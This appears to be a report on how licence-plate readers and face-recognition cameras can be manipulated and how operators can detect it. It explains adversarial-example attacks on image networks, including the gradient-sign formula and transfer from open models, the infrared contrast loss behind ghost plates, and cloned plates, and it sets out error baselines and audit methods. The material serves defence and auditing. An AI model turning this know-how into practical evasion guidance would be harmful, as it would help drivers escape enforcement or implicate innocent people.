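# Manipulation of Licence-Plate Readers and Other Recognition Cameras, and How It Is Detected

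## How recognition cameras work and where they can be manipulated

Recognition cameras use software to identify what passes in front of them. Some read vehicle licence plates, some compare faces with stored pictures, and some pick out people or vehicles in a scene and follow them. Plate readers are called ALPR (automated license plate reader) in the United States and ANPR (automatic number plate recognition) in the United Kingdom. Plate reading began in Britain in the mid-1970s as an aid to terrorism investigations, according to Seets's *What We Know* (2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center. American public safety agencies now use it widely.

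Each of these systems turns light into an image and extracts a result from it, such as a plate number, which an officer may then act on. In this report, manipulation means deliberately interfering at any point in that process to produce a wrong result or none. Detecting it starts with knowing how the system behaves without interference.

### From passing car to police alert

A plate reader on a pole first needs a trigger to detect a passing car. This may be a roadside sensor or software that checks the video for movement. The camera then takes one or more pictures, usually with a flash of infrared light, which people cannot see. The plate's reflective surface sends the flash back towards the camera, so the characters stand out even at night. Police also mount readers on patrol cars and trailers, and those on patrol cars also read parked cars, according to *Automated License Plate Readers*,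 a guide from the EFF, a digital-rights group.

Cameras differ a good deal at this stage. In Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, the consultant Jon Polly argues that Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, uses fairly conventional surveillance cameras that depend heavily on light and weather. He contrasts them with specialised cameras that read plates accurately at up to 200 miles per hour.

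The software works in two steps. First, a detector searches the picture for a plate and returns a rectangle with a confidence score. If the score falls below a set threshold, the software discards the rectangle and records no reading for the car. Otherwise, a character reader takes the cropped rectangle, computes a probability for each possible letter or digit in each position, and returns the most likely string. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) examined an open-source reader that uses a separate neural network for each step. A tester should also treat the steps separately, because a detector failure leaves the car out of the record, while a character-reader failure produces a normal-looking entry with a wrong character, which is much harder to notice.

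In British police rules, a "read" is the characters recognised on a plate, together with the time, place and camera. Under the Home Office's *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026), police-owned systems must also keep a close-up of the plate so that someone can compare it with the text, but a picture of the whole vehicle is optional. This is a drawback for auditors, because a close-up of a cloned plate (one bearing another vehicle's registration) looks correct, and only the wider picture can show that the plate is on the wrong car.

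The system then compares the plate with a watch list, which American police call a hot list. *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026), a report by the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury in California, describes the usual American arrangement, in which the camera sends its record to a cloud database that checks it against lists of stolen vehicles, outstanding warrants and missing persons. In Britain, the lists come from the Police National Computer, the vehicle licensing agency, the motor insurers' bureau and individual users, according to the police's data protection assessment, *National ANPR Service* (2025). Patrol cars carry copies of the lists and can raise alerts on their own when the main system is offline.

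The British standards give fixed cameras four seconds from reading a plate to raising an alarm, and mobile cameras six. Systems must meet those limits for 95% of reads. This leaves little time for anyone to inspect the picture before the alarm goes out, so in practice whoever receives the alarm has to check it. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, accordingly advises that identification by plate should not replace other enquiries and an officer's own discretion.

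Some systems no longer rely on the plate alone. Officers can search Flock's records for a green sedan with a particular bumper sticker, for example, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*. Critics object to this on privacy grounds, but it also gives defenders a second description of the vehicle to check against the plate.

### How faces and moving people differ

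Face matching starts in the same way, with a detector that finds a face. A network then converts the face into a list of numbers, designed so that two pictures of the same person give similar numbers. The software compares these numbers with those of every face on the watch list and sends an alert when the similarity passes a threshold. Unlike a plate reading, which normally has to match an entry exactly, a face match is always a matter of degree. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more people on the watch list.

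Cameras that detect people or vehicles may have no watch list, but they need to follow each target continuously. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a research survey by Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), describes systems that combine detection with tracking over many frames and often add thermal cameras at night. Such a system can miss a person, report one who is not there, or attach one person's track to another. A pattern that hides someone for a single frame may achieve little if the tracker picks the person up again in the next. Plate readers have less of this protection. Flock's cameras take snapshots of passing vehicles and do not follow them, so a wrong reading may stand until the car reaches another camera.

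### How many cameras there are

Flock told Axios that it has over 120,000 cameras in the United States (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). Public maps allow a rough check of that figure. Seets, using the volunteer-built OpenStreetMap, puts the number above 100,000, and a map called Finding Flock listed about 140,000 plate readers of all makes when Axios (2026) reported on it in September. About 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 police agencies are Flock customers, according to Security Management. San Mateo County had more than 582 cameras at the end of March 2026.

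The police assessment for Britain, updated in March 2026, counts 12,076 camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras, which together send over 100 million reads a day to the national systems. In a parliamentary answer, the Home Office's *Automatic Number Plate Recognition* (2026), the minister Sarah Jones gave the same 12,076 as the number of "camera locations" and added that councils, car parks and petrol stations run many more cameras for their own purposes. A month earlier, a parliamentary group had reported more than 18,000 cameras and around 90 million reads a day, according to the RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*. The camera totals may differ because one location can hold several cameras.

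The American volume is less certain. Boing Boing's *License plate cameras scan 20 billion vehicles a month* takes its figure second-hand from the technology site TechSpot, which also counted more than 100,000 readers. The figure is at least plausible, because it works out at up to 6,700 scans per reader per day, compared with about 7,200 from the British assessment's figures. At British volumes, a manipulation that affected one reading in a million would affect a hundred readings a day, which nobody would find by browsing.

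### Why a small change can alter the answer

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a change to a picture that a person could hardly see could make an image-recognition network give a wrong answer. The researchers found such changes by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same change often caused errors in a second network trained on different pictures. According to a catalogue of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the American standards institute, researchers had already tricked simpler spam filters in related ways in 2004.

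An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by a bounded amount, choosing the alteration so as to raise the model's error. The bound is what makes the idea interesting, since anyone can change an answer by replacing the whole picture. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper whose title is also its main claim, the bound is a small distance between the original and the altered image. The best-known recipe for such a change, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets it out, is:

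$$r = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* is the correct answer, and *θ* is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *J* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which changing each pixel would increase the loss. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount *ε* in that direction, and *r* is the resulting change to the picture.

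A simplified classifier shows why this works. Suppose it has to decide whether a character is a B or an 8 from a picture of 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. It classifies the character as a B if the total is positive and as an 8 if the total is negative. Suppose one picture of a B scores +1.5.

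Now suppose an attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, about five steps on the usual scale of 256, following the formula by darkening pixels with positive weights and lightening those with negative weights. Each pixel lowers the total by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. A thousand pixels together lower the score by 2.0, to −0.5, so the classifier outputs 8.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.06 (0.002 times the square root of 1,000), which is far too little. So a classifier can handle sensor noise well and still fail against a much fainter change that someone has computed. The gap widens with more pixels, because the coordinated effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels and the random effect only in proportion to its square root.

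Real networks are more complicated than simple sums, but in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums for the same reasoning to apply. Their main evidence was the success of their recipe, which took little computation. The explanation has not held up well in its simple form. Many networks divide their possible inputs into a great number of regions and follow a linear rule within each one. Under Goodfellow's account, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the two lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The toy example is therefore best treated as an intuition for how many small effects add up. The attacks work whichever explanation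 is right, but without a settled theory nobody can tell from a network's design that it is safe.

The formula also assumes that the attacker can set each pixel, which a driver cannot do. Kalidasu and Ganapathy point out that such changes require access to the picture after the camera takes it and before the software reads it. A physical adversarial pattern has to work through the lens instead, at varying distances and angles and in changing light. Its designers usually stop trying to make it nearly invisible and limit the area it covers.

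### Five places where manipulation can enter

| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | Where a defender may find traces |
|---|---|---|
| The object | The plate, vehicle, clothing or face | Stored pictures, if a person looks at them |
| The light | The illumination that reaches the plate or the lens | Glare or odd exposure in stored pictures |
| The camera | Its view, focus, power or settings | A drop or shift in that camera's readings |
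| The software or data link | The picture, the reading or the model itself | System logs and file checks |
| The watch list | The entries behind each comparison | The record of additions and deletions |

Changing the object requires no access to the police system, which probably explains why ghost plates (readable to a person but often not to a camera) and cloned plates dominate the British debate. A cloned plate works without any software failure, because every stage correctly processes a false plate. Attacks that use light are harder to investigate. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that researchers treat optical attacks as a separate field because projection, reflection and sensor effects pose different problems from printed patterns. Infrared attacks are harder still because a roadside witness may have seen nothing unusual.

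Attacks on the camera can be crude. Axios reports that some opponents of Flock have sabotaged its cameras. A camera that has stopped working is easy to spot, but one that someone has turned slightly away from its lane may keep producing readings for weeks.

The data link deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a false picture inserted there can be archived as evidence. A British rule allows staff to type readings into the national system only to correct a misread or test a camera's connection, so a typed entry made for any other reason needs explaining. Attackers who reach the software may also tamper with the model or its training data, which NIST calls poisoning. Deleting a watch-list entry prevents an alert even when the camera, the detector and the character reader all work correctly. The British standards require a log of every addition to the list and every deletion from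 it.

A security review would naturally start with NIST's catalogue, which covers little beyond the learning system. It lists six capabilities that an attacker might have, such as control of the training data or of the inputs. A review based only on the catalogue will miss someone turning a camera on its bracket, which fits the list loosely at best, and someone editing a watch list, which does not fit it at all.

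### What attackers want and what they know

Kalidasu and Ganapathy divide attacks on plate readers into disruption, where the system fails or returns any wrong answer, and impersonation, where it returns a particular wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Impersonation is generally harder because the system must produce one specific string. It can also do more harm to other people, because it places somebody else's car at the scene, and if that car is on a watch list, officers may stop an innocent driver. Disruption lets one car go unrecorded and triggers no alert, so nobody has a reason to look. British cameras that can photograph a vehicle without finding a plate must log it as unread, and those entries are the natural place to search.

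Attacks are also divided by what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient in the formula directly. A black-box attacker does not know the weights and can at most submit pictures and see the answers. NIST also recognises gray-box attackers, who know, for example, the model's architecture but not its weights. It considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks mainly a way to test a system against the worst case.

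Drivers passing a police camera are in an even weaker position than NIST's usual black-box attacker, because they never see what the camera read. However, Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that a pattern computed against one model can also work on another, an effect called transfer. Drivers can therefore compute a pattern against a freely available model and hope that it also works on the police's. Keeping the police model secret gives some protection, but experiments on commercial cameras are needed to show how much.

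### Ordinary error and misuse by staff

Most misreads are accidental, with causes such as dirt, rain, low sun or a bent plate. A single wrong character in the recorded plate number looks the same whether the cause was accidental or deliberate, so an investigator has to look for evidence of intent elsewhere, such as in the stored picture, repeated failures for one vehicle, or the system's logs.

Authorised staff can also misuse the cameras without manipulating them. According to Axios, an internal investigation in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, found that an officer had used the cameras more than 40 times to track a former partner. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, reports that dozens of officers have been arrested, dismissed or otherwise disciplined for personal use. In such cases the cameras and software worked correctly, but the officers had no legitimate reason to use them, so the remedies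 are supervision and access control rather than tests of recognition. An employee who secretly adds a plate to a watch list or removes one is manipulating the system, because that changes which cars the police stop.

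## Measuring ordinary errors before looking for manipulation

A plate reader makes mistakes every day without anyone interfering with it, and mud or low sun can cause the same failures as a deliberately altered plate. An alert for an innocent car may come from a manipulated plate, an accidental misread or a watch-list entry that somebody forgot to delete. To tell whether this week's failures are unusual, operators need a baseline record of how often each kind normally happens at each camera.

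### Ordinary faults that look like attacks

The screws that hold a plate on can cause misreads that look like an attack. In *Accuracy of Automatic Number Plate Recognition*, Rhead, Gurney and colleagues examined 700 British misreads in about 2012 and traced 72.6% to the screws and caps that hold plates on. Marks on the plate accounted for another 23%, and illegal typefaces for less than 1%. A screw or cap that a person barely notices can show up as a dark spot in an infrared picture, and the character reader may treat the spot as part of a character if it falls inside one.

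The researchers then followed ten police cars that each had a screw through the same character. Over two months, cameras captured these cars 997 times and misread them 284 times, a rate of 28.5%. After the researchers fitted smaller screws to five of the cars, the cameras misread one capture out of 359. The comparison is rough because it sets all ten cars against only five of them at a later date, but such a large drop leaves little doubt that the original screws were the cause. Anyone searching the logs for drivers evading the cameras would have ranked these ten cars near the top because of their misreads.

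Newer software may handle screws better, so the 72.6% figure may no longer hold. Even so, a failure can be frequent and specific to one vehicle without any manipulation.

### What an accuracy figure counts

The Home Office's *Guidance on ANPR Performance Assessment and Optimisation* (Lyons, 2020) defines two measures. The capture rate is the share of passing plates visible to a person that the camera detects and logs, even if it misreads them. The read rate is the share of logged plates for which the camera gets every character right. If the system logs a passing car several times and misreads the plate in any of those entries, the whole passage counts as a misread.

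Under the *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement*, a fixed camera must capture 98% of plates and read 95% of those correctly. A camera that just meets both requirements correctly logs 93.1% of passing vehicles. A camera in a moving patrol car must capture only 80% of plates, so it can meet the standard while correctly logging 76% of vehicles.

Accuracy per character is higher than accuracy per plate. If a plate has seven characters and most misreads involve only one, a camera that reads 95% of plates correctly gets about 99.3% of characters right. Accuracy per alert can be far lower than any of these. The table gives all four scores for an imaginary fixed camera that just meets the British standard, and the last score is calculated below.

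| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Per character | Characters read correctly on captured plates | about 99.3% |
| Per plate (read rate) | Captured plates with every character correct | 95% |
| Per passing vehicle | Vehicles with a correct entry in the log | 93.1% |
| Per alert | Alerts in which the plate really was on the watch list | about 32% |

A tester also has to check which plates the calculation includes. The 98% in the British standards applies only to plates that a person could see from the camera's position and that meet the legal requirements for reflectivity. Plates with altered reflective surfaces are therefore excluded, and a camera could miss all of them and still pass. Lyons asks testers to include non-standard plates and to record every plate that the camera could not detect. The excluded plates are the ones that matter to someone looking for manipulation,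 so it makes sense to publish the official score and count those plates separately.

The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport* (2023) warned of up to 2.4 million misreads a day, the best-known British error figure. The commissioner, Fraser Sampson, did not count misreads but calculated the figure by assuming 97% accuracy across as many as 80 million daily reads. An earlier speech, the UK government's *The long and winding road*, used the same 97% with 25 to 40 million reads and arrived at 750,000 to 1.2 million misreads. The estimate rose because the cameras were reading more plates, so the increase is not evidence that they had become less accurate.

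At the current volume of about 100 million reads a day, the same assumption gives three million misreads a day, and the 95% minimum in the standards would allow five million. A rare manipulation would not stand out among that many errors.

### Why most alerts can be false

Most misreads do no immediate harm, because the wrong characters match nothing on the watch list. The few that do match produce false alerts, which can outnumber true alerts even when the camera works well. The following example uses invented numbers.

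Suppose a system makes a million readings, of which 50 are of wanted vehicles. It reads 95% of plates correctly, so about 47 of the 50 set off a true alert. Suppose also that one reading in 10,000 is a misread that happens to match a listed plate. That makes about 100 false alerts. Of the 147 or so alerts that officers receive, roughly two-thirds are false. In general:

$$\text{share of alerts that are true} = \frac{w\,r}{w\,r + (1-w)\,f}$$

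Here *w* is the share of readings that are of wanted vehicles, *r* is the read rate, and *f* is the chance that a reading of any other vehicle comes out as a listed plate. Because *w* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *r*. If the camera read every wanted plate perfectly with *f* unchanged, two-thirds of alerts would still be false (100 false and 50 true). If 500 wanted vehicles passed instead of 50, at the original read rate, there would be 475 true alerts and 100 false ones, and the false share would drop to about 17%.

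A longer watch list also tends to produce more false alerts, because doubling the number of listed plates roughly doubles the chance that a random misread will match one of them. Two towns with identical cameras can therefore report very different numbers of false alerts, and one town's number can jump overnight when somebody loads a longer list.

One early American case suggests that one in 10,000 is not a harsh assumption. TheBlaze's *License plate readers in this city track 263430 cars* (2014) reports that police in Menlo Park, California, got 141 matches from about 260,000 readings, and that a police staff report attributed the "vast majority" to false reads. If nearly all of them were false, that is about one false alert for every 1,800 readings. This figure is only rough, because the equipment is long out of date and TheBlaze's account is second-hand.

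Some false alerts occur even when the camera reads the plate correctly. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an explanation of one in which the watch list contained 34 DTM and the car's plate was 34 10 DTM. The system raised the alert because police had asked for alerts on partial matches, which help when a witness remembers only some of the characters. This setting produces more false alerts but misses fewer wanted cars. An auditor who counted all of those alerts as misreads would overstate the camera's error rate.

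### Roseville: 71% of alerts misread

Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 alerts for stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to felonies and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct matches. The department says no misread led to a stop or an arrest, because staff compare the picture with the listed plate before officers act. Carscoops, drawing on records obtained by Business Insider, dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024.

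Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town* says in its full headline that the cameras get plates right only 29% of the time, but that figure is the share of alerts that were correct, not the share of all plates read correctly. In the illustration above, a camera reads 95% of plates correctly, yet 68% of its alerts are false, which is close to Roseville's 71%. The false-alert rate alone therefore cannot show whether the city's cameras were bad or ordinary. Finding out would require checking a sample of all readings, including the great majority that set off no alert.

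Emails in the records that Carscoops describes are further evidence of a real fault. In them, supervisors complained of repeated missed vehicles and "blatant misreads". A Flock product manager replied that he was writing code to improve the system and that the company was working on a way to detect missed vehicles automatically.

Jalopnik reports Flock's explanation that Roseville had asked for an unusual installation. The cameras photographed only the backs of vehicles, to avoid recording faces. They were also older models and stood higher and further from the traffic than Flock normally recommends. This explanation is plausible, since Lyons warns that steep angles make plates harder to read and that too wide a view makes them appear too small.

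The rear view is a weaker excuse for the misreads. For cameras covering several lanes, the British standards lower the required capture rate from 98% to 90% when vehicles are driving away, but leave the read rate at 95%. That suggests a rear view should mainly cause missed plates rather than misreads. Jalopnik also objects that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment, so it could have replaced or moved the cameras. A similar review of alerts at a standard Flock site would test the company's account.

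One driver in Roseville set off false alerts at least six times because the cameras kept confusing a 9 with an 8, according to TechSpot. A supervisor joked about having memorised the plate. Jalopnik points out that if someone steals that car, officers have already learned to ignore its alerts. It is better to record the misread against the vehicle, with the picture, and still check every new alert.

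Flock's own accuracy figures are much better, but they measure other things. Jalopnik reports that the company has at various times claimed accuracy of 93% to 99%. Flock also says that police flag only nine in every million alerts as inaccurate, a claim that Security Management could not verify. At that rate, it would take over 110 million alerts to produce the 1,011 errors that Roseville found in 1,427 alerts. The gap is most likely because Roseville reviewed every alert, whereas Flock's figure depends on officers reporting mistakes. A low number of reports is weak evidence of accuracy unless the number of alerts that officers checked is also known.

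### Los Angeles: correct readings, outdated lists

In Los Angeles, the documented errors were in the watch lists. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the city's police cameras made 210,568,103 readings. Officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate matches to listed plates, but further investigation showed that the vehicles were not stolen and should no longer have been on the list. In the same two months, alerts led police to 337 stolen vehicles, about twice as many.

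The inspector general cites records that agencies had not updated after a vehicle was recovered. An entry stays in the state's database until the agency that made it removes it. The police department told 404 Media that such errors generally came from delays by other agencies or by owners (*LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*). 404 Media also says that officers pulled over 161 innocent people, but the review describes 161 alerts and does not give the number that ended in a stop. A better camera would not have prevented any of these errors, and a test of the read rate would have counted all 161 as correct reads.

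The review is less useful for estimating how often alerts are wrong. The 210 million readings come from all the department's cameras, while the outcomes cover only alerts from cameras built into patrol cars, so dividing one by the other gives a meaningless rate. The in-car cameras produced about 50,180 alerts on 5,911 different plates, partly because several patrol cars at one scene each read the same plate. An operator who counts raw alerts could mistake these repeated alerts for a fault or an attack.

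The inspector general warns that the outcome data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did. If an officer selected nothing, the software recorded "no action taken", so the 4,575 entries under that heading include both officers who chose to take no action and officers who made no selection. In another 1,182 cases, the recorded action did not match what had happened.

Some of these alerts did involve manipulation. Police recovered 24 stolen plates from vehicles that nobody had reported stolen, and according to the review, thieves move plates between vehicles to avoid capture. The cameras read those plates correctly too. To see whether such cases are becoming more common, an auditor would need an outcome form that separates misreads, partial matches, outdated entries and plates on the wrong vehicle.

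### What the baseline should record

A basic error record shows, for each camera and hour, how many vehicles passed, how many plates the camera captured, how many vehicles it logged as unread, and how many plates it misread in a checked sample. Alerts need to be counted separately, with repeats removed and the cause of each false alert noted.

Hourly figures matter because a daily average hides short failures. Suppose traffic is even through the day and a camera reads 97% of plates correctly for 23 hours but only 60% during one hour of low sun. Its daily average is still over 95%, so it meets the standard. Someone who knew about that hour could exploit it, and an auditor unaware of it might mistake ordinary misreads for an attack.

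The log should record the weather, light, approximate traffic speed and camera settings with each count. Plate type means the issuing state or country, the design, and whether the camera saw the front or rear plate. If a new design causes errors everywhere, the character reader probably needs retraining. The log should also include the length of the watch list and the dates of cleaning, repairs and software updates, since any of these can change the counts without an attack.

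All of this requires an independent record of what was on the plates. The most reliable method in Lyons's guidance is to film the same traffic with a separate video camera, have a person write down every plate, and compare the result with the plate reader's log. A person does this because a second piece of software might make the same mistakes. Counting passing vehicles and checking the stored pictures takes less work, but it cannot explain why the camera missed a vehicle. Driving known police cars past is easier still, but Lyons notes that fleet cars tend to be newer and cleaner than most, which may make the camera look more accurate than it is.

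The British standards require tests by day and by night when a camera is installed, and a check of its read rate at least once a year on a sample of at least 250 readings. If a camera falls below the standard and nobody fixes it within 30 days, its data feed has to stop. A yearly check can miss a fault that lasts a month. Between checks, Lyons suggests recording how many plates each camera detects over a representative period, such as a weekday. This shows when a camera starts to miss vehicles, but the count includes misread plates, so it can stay steady while the readings get worse.

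Lyons's form for recording errors lists mud, cracks and badly placed screws alongside taped characters and altered reflective surfaces. Putting accidental and deliberate causes on one form is sensible. The entry should describe what is visible, such as a dark mark across the third character, and leave intent to an investigator. Keeping the pictures also helps, because if some drivers were already using altered plates when the operator first measured the camera, the failed reads of those plates were counted in the normal error rate, and the operator can discover this later only by checking the pictures.

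### Which departures deserve inspection

Repeated errors on one vehicle are worth checking but hard to find, because the system logs a misread car under the wrong registration. A search for the real plate therefore returns only the correct readings. One method is to compare neighbouring cameras for readings a few minutes apart that differ by a single character. Another is to look for recorded registrations that belong to no vehicle, or to a different make from the one in the picture.

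Chance alone will produce some of these cases. If every reading had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a car that passed 20 times would be misread once on average. About one car in 3,000 would be misread six times or more, which makes around 30 cars in a town with 100,000 regular drivers. Real misreads cluster on particular plates, as the police cars with badly placed screws showed, so the true list would be longer and most drivers on it would be innocent, but it would still be short enough for someone to look at the pictures. The cause is probably on the plate if the car is misread at every camera, and more likely the camera's angle or lighting if it is misread at only one.

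When one camera's count falls suddenly, operators should compare it with the count on the same weekday in earlier weeks and with the count at the next camera along the road. If both cameras' counts have fallen, traffic has probably changed. If only one has, the usual explanations, according to Lyons, include a blocked view, lost focus, a faulty lamp, vandalism, and wind or vibration that has shifted the camera. Timing helps to tell these apart, because foliage blocks the view gradually, over weeks, whereas a knocked bracket or a covered lens changes the count from one hour to the next. Comparing a current picture with one from the day of installation will usually show whether the camera has moved, but not who or what moved it.

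Clusters of similar misreads should be sorted by what they have in common. If one camera misreads many different cars in the same way, its lens may be dirty or the lighting poor. If the same mistake appears at every camera on the same day, a software update is probably the cause. Some clustering is normal even without a fault. In the study by Rhead and colleagues, two of the seven character positions accounted for half of the misreads caused by screws.

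The most suspicious cluster of errors is one in which the camera reads several different vehicles as the same wrong registration, because an attacker trying to impersonate a particular car would want that result. This can still happen by accident if each vehicle's real plate differs from that registration by one look-alike character, such as an 8 for a B. A reading with three wrong characters from a sharp picture of a clean plate is much less likely to be accidental, and an investigator should review it while the original picture still exists.

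## Plates made unreadable or copied, and how they are found

Most documented manipulation on the road involves ghost plates and cloned plates. A ghost plate looks different in infrared and in ordinary light, so comparing the two views can expose it. A cloned plate carries a copied registration and looks right in both views, so a defender has to examine the vehicle or the places where the registration appears.

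### Why a plate can look normal to a person and blank to a camera

The face of a number plate is retroreflective, meaning it returns light towards its source even when the plate is turned slightly away. Tiny glass beads or prisms in the surface bend and reflect each ray back almost along the line on which it arrived. A plate reader's infrared lamp sits beside its lens, so the plate's background reflects the flash back to the camera, while the characters absorb it and appear dark.

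A person at the roadside sees the plate by daylight or street light, which comes from many directions and at visible wavelengths. How a surface looks in that light is a poor guide to how it looks in infrared. For example, the screw caps that cause so many ordinary misreads are white to the eye, but according to Rhead and colleagues they look black in infrared because their plastic absorbs the light that the plate around them reflects.

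The character reader depends on contrast, the difference in brightness between the background and the characters as a share of their total:

$$C = \frac{b - c}{b + c}$$

Here *b* is the brightness of the background in the infrared picture and *c* is the brightness of the characters. Suppose that on a normal plate the background measures 100 and the characters 5, in invented units, which gives a contrast of about 0.90. If something dulls the background to 7, the contrast falls to 0.17 and the plate looks almost uniformly dark. If the characters measure 80 against a normal background, the contrast falls to 0.11 and the plate looks almost uniformly bright. In both cases the plate can keep its full contrast in daylight, so a passing officer notices nothing.

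The loss may affect the whole plate or only some characters. BBC News' *Thousands of 'ghost' plates detected in trial* shows a plate on which a camera could read only one letter. A plate that looks completely blank to the camera will probably go unread, while one missing only one or two characters is more likely to be misread.

Some cameras can read plates by natural light in good conditions, but all of them need infrared in the dark, according to the West Midlands police and crime commissioner's office, cited by BBC News. A ghost plate may therefore defeat some cameras only at night. An auditor could look for vehicles that several cameras read by day and none read after dark, a pattern that a faulty lamp would not explain.

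### Where "one in 15" comes from

A camera trial in Birmingham that reported thousands of ghost plates prompted a parliamentary inquiry, according to BBC News' *'Ghost' plates inquiry after thousands detected*. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety, an informal group of parliamentarians without the powers of an official committee, published *Ghosts on the road* in December 2025. The report called the plate system a "gaping hole" in security and policing, and recommended a standard plate design, a ban on raised characters and far fewer licensed sellers.

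The inquiry's best-known figure is that one in 15 British vehicles may have an illegal plate. The figure is older than the inquiry, and its meaning has changed between accounts. Regtransfers, which sells registrations, quotes the report in *UK's flawed number plates system "a threat to national security"*. Press coverage includes Lancefield (2025), *Crackdown on ghost number plates urged over threat to ‘national security’*, and Visavadia (2025), *Criminals roam free as DVLA number plates crisis floods UK roads*.

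| Date | Account | What the one in 15 refers to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Drivers who may be using "anti-ANPR technology" |
| December 2025 | The inquiry's report, as Regtransfers quotes it | Plates that cameras may be unable to read |
| December 2025 | RAC | Vehicles that may carry modified, non-compliant plates |
| December 2025 | Lancefield | Vehicles that may use plates designed to evade cameras |
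| December 2025 | Visavadia | Vehicles "found to be fitted with ghost number plates" |

The commissioner attributed the figure to "one recent estimate" and gave no author or method. Two years later the inquiry attributed it to "recent reports". Neither describes carrying out a count, so there is no sample to check or margin of error to calculate. The figure may still be about right, but the inquiry did not establish it, and press accounts that call it a finding or the work of researchers overstate the evidence.

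The descriptions in the table also cover different groups of vehicles, and only some illegal plates and some unreadable ones are attempts at evasion. A camera may read a plate with illegal spacing without trouble, and a muddy plate may be unreadable although its owner has done nothing to it.

Plates with raised plastic characters, sold as "3D" and "4D" plates, are hard to sort by the buyer's intent. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), which registers British vehicles, has said that raised characters are legal if the plate meets the British Standard, according to Regtransfers. The West Midlands commissioner's office agrees, but adds that some of these plates contain reflective material that cameras cannot pick up. When a camera misses a plate, the effect on the operator is the same whatever the buyer intended. But many buyers presumably just like the look, so the number of raised-character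 plates does not measure how many people are hiding from the police. The DVLA's chief executive told the inquiry that the problem had "gotten out of hand" and that he hoped to end the sale of these plates.

Rhead and colleagues complained in about 2012 that the British Standard for plates then in force was ambiguous about infrared, and that its test light did not extend to the wavelengths some cameras used. A manufacturer could have followed the test and still made a plate that those cameras read poorly. The standard has changed since then, but older plates remain on the road.

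Other counts vary widely. According to the RAC, Transport for London found non-compliant plates on 41% of licensed taxis in a round of 1,000 vehicle checks. The City of Wolverhampton Council reports that a joint operation in Wolverhampton, Birmingham, central London and at Manchester Airport checked over 80 vehicles and found one with an illegal reflective front plate. If one vehicle in 15 had such a plate, a random sample of 80 would contain about five, and the chance of finding one or none would be only about 3%. But roadside operations do not sample vehicles at random. Taxi drivers pay airport and road charges many times a week, so they have more reason than most to evade cameras, and a small operation can find few illegal plates by chance.

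The London taxi figure later fell from 41% to 38% in a round of about 800 checks. The RAC takes this as a sign that enforcement was working, but the evidence is weak. Even if every vehicle checked was a taxi, samples of this size would differ by three points or more about one time in five by chance alone. The two rounds also may not have counted the same thing, because the release describes the 41% as "non-compliant plates" and the 38% as "ghost or stealth plates".

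The inquiry's report, as Regtransfers quotes it, also says that 10–15% of traffic offences in London, around 13,000 a month, were rejected because the plate was unreadable. This figure comes closer to measuring the harm, but it cannot show the share of ghost plates in traffic, because drivers who expect cameras not to identify them probably commit more offences and because the total also includes dirty and damaged plates.

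A proper estimate would not be expensive. If the true share is near one in 15, a random sample of about 2,400 vehicles would measure it to within one percentage point. Someone would have to examine each plate in both kinds of light and record legal faults separately from unreadable characters.

According to Regtransfers, the RAC, the British Number Plate Manufacturers Association and the Motor Insurers' Bureau funded the inquiry. The manufacturers' association represents the companies that make most British plates, and its members might gain from rules that drive out small sellers. The recommendations may still be right, but this possible conflict of interest is another reason to want figures that others can check.

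### Comparing infrared and visible pictures of one plate

To find a ghost plate, a camera must take two pictures of it at almost the same moment, one in infrared and one in visible light. The software first locates the plate in the visible picture, where it looks normal, because a detector that searches only the infrared picture may find no plate. It then examines the same area of the infrared picture. The character reader reads both pictures, and the software compares the two strings and the contrast of each character. If the visible picture gives a clear registration and the infrared one gives a blank or a different string, the system flags the vehicle for a person to examine.

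A system that flagged every difference between infrared and visible images would flag too many ordinary plates in Britain to be useful. Rhead and colleagues examined 1,238 vehicles and found visible screws on 78% of them and screws within the characters on 63%. Many of those fixings would show up as dark spots in infrared but not in visible light. The researchers stress that cameras misread only a small share of these plates. A detector should therefore look for a loss of contrast across one or more whole characters and give little weight to a small round mark at a fixing point.

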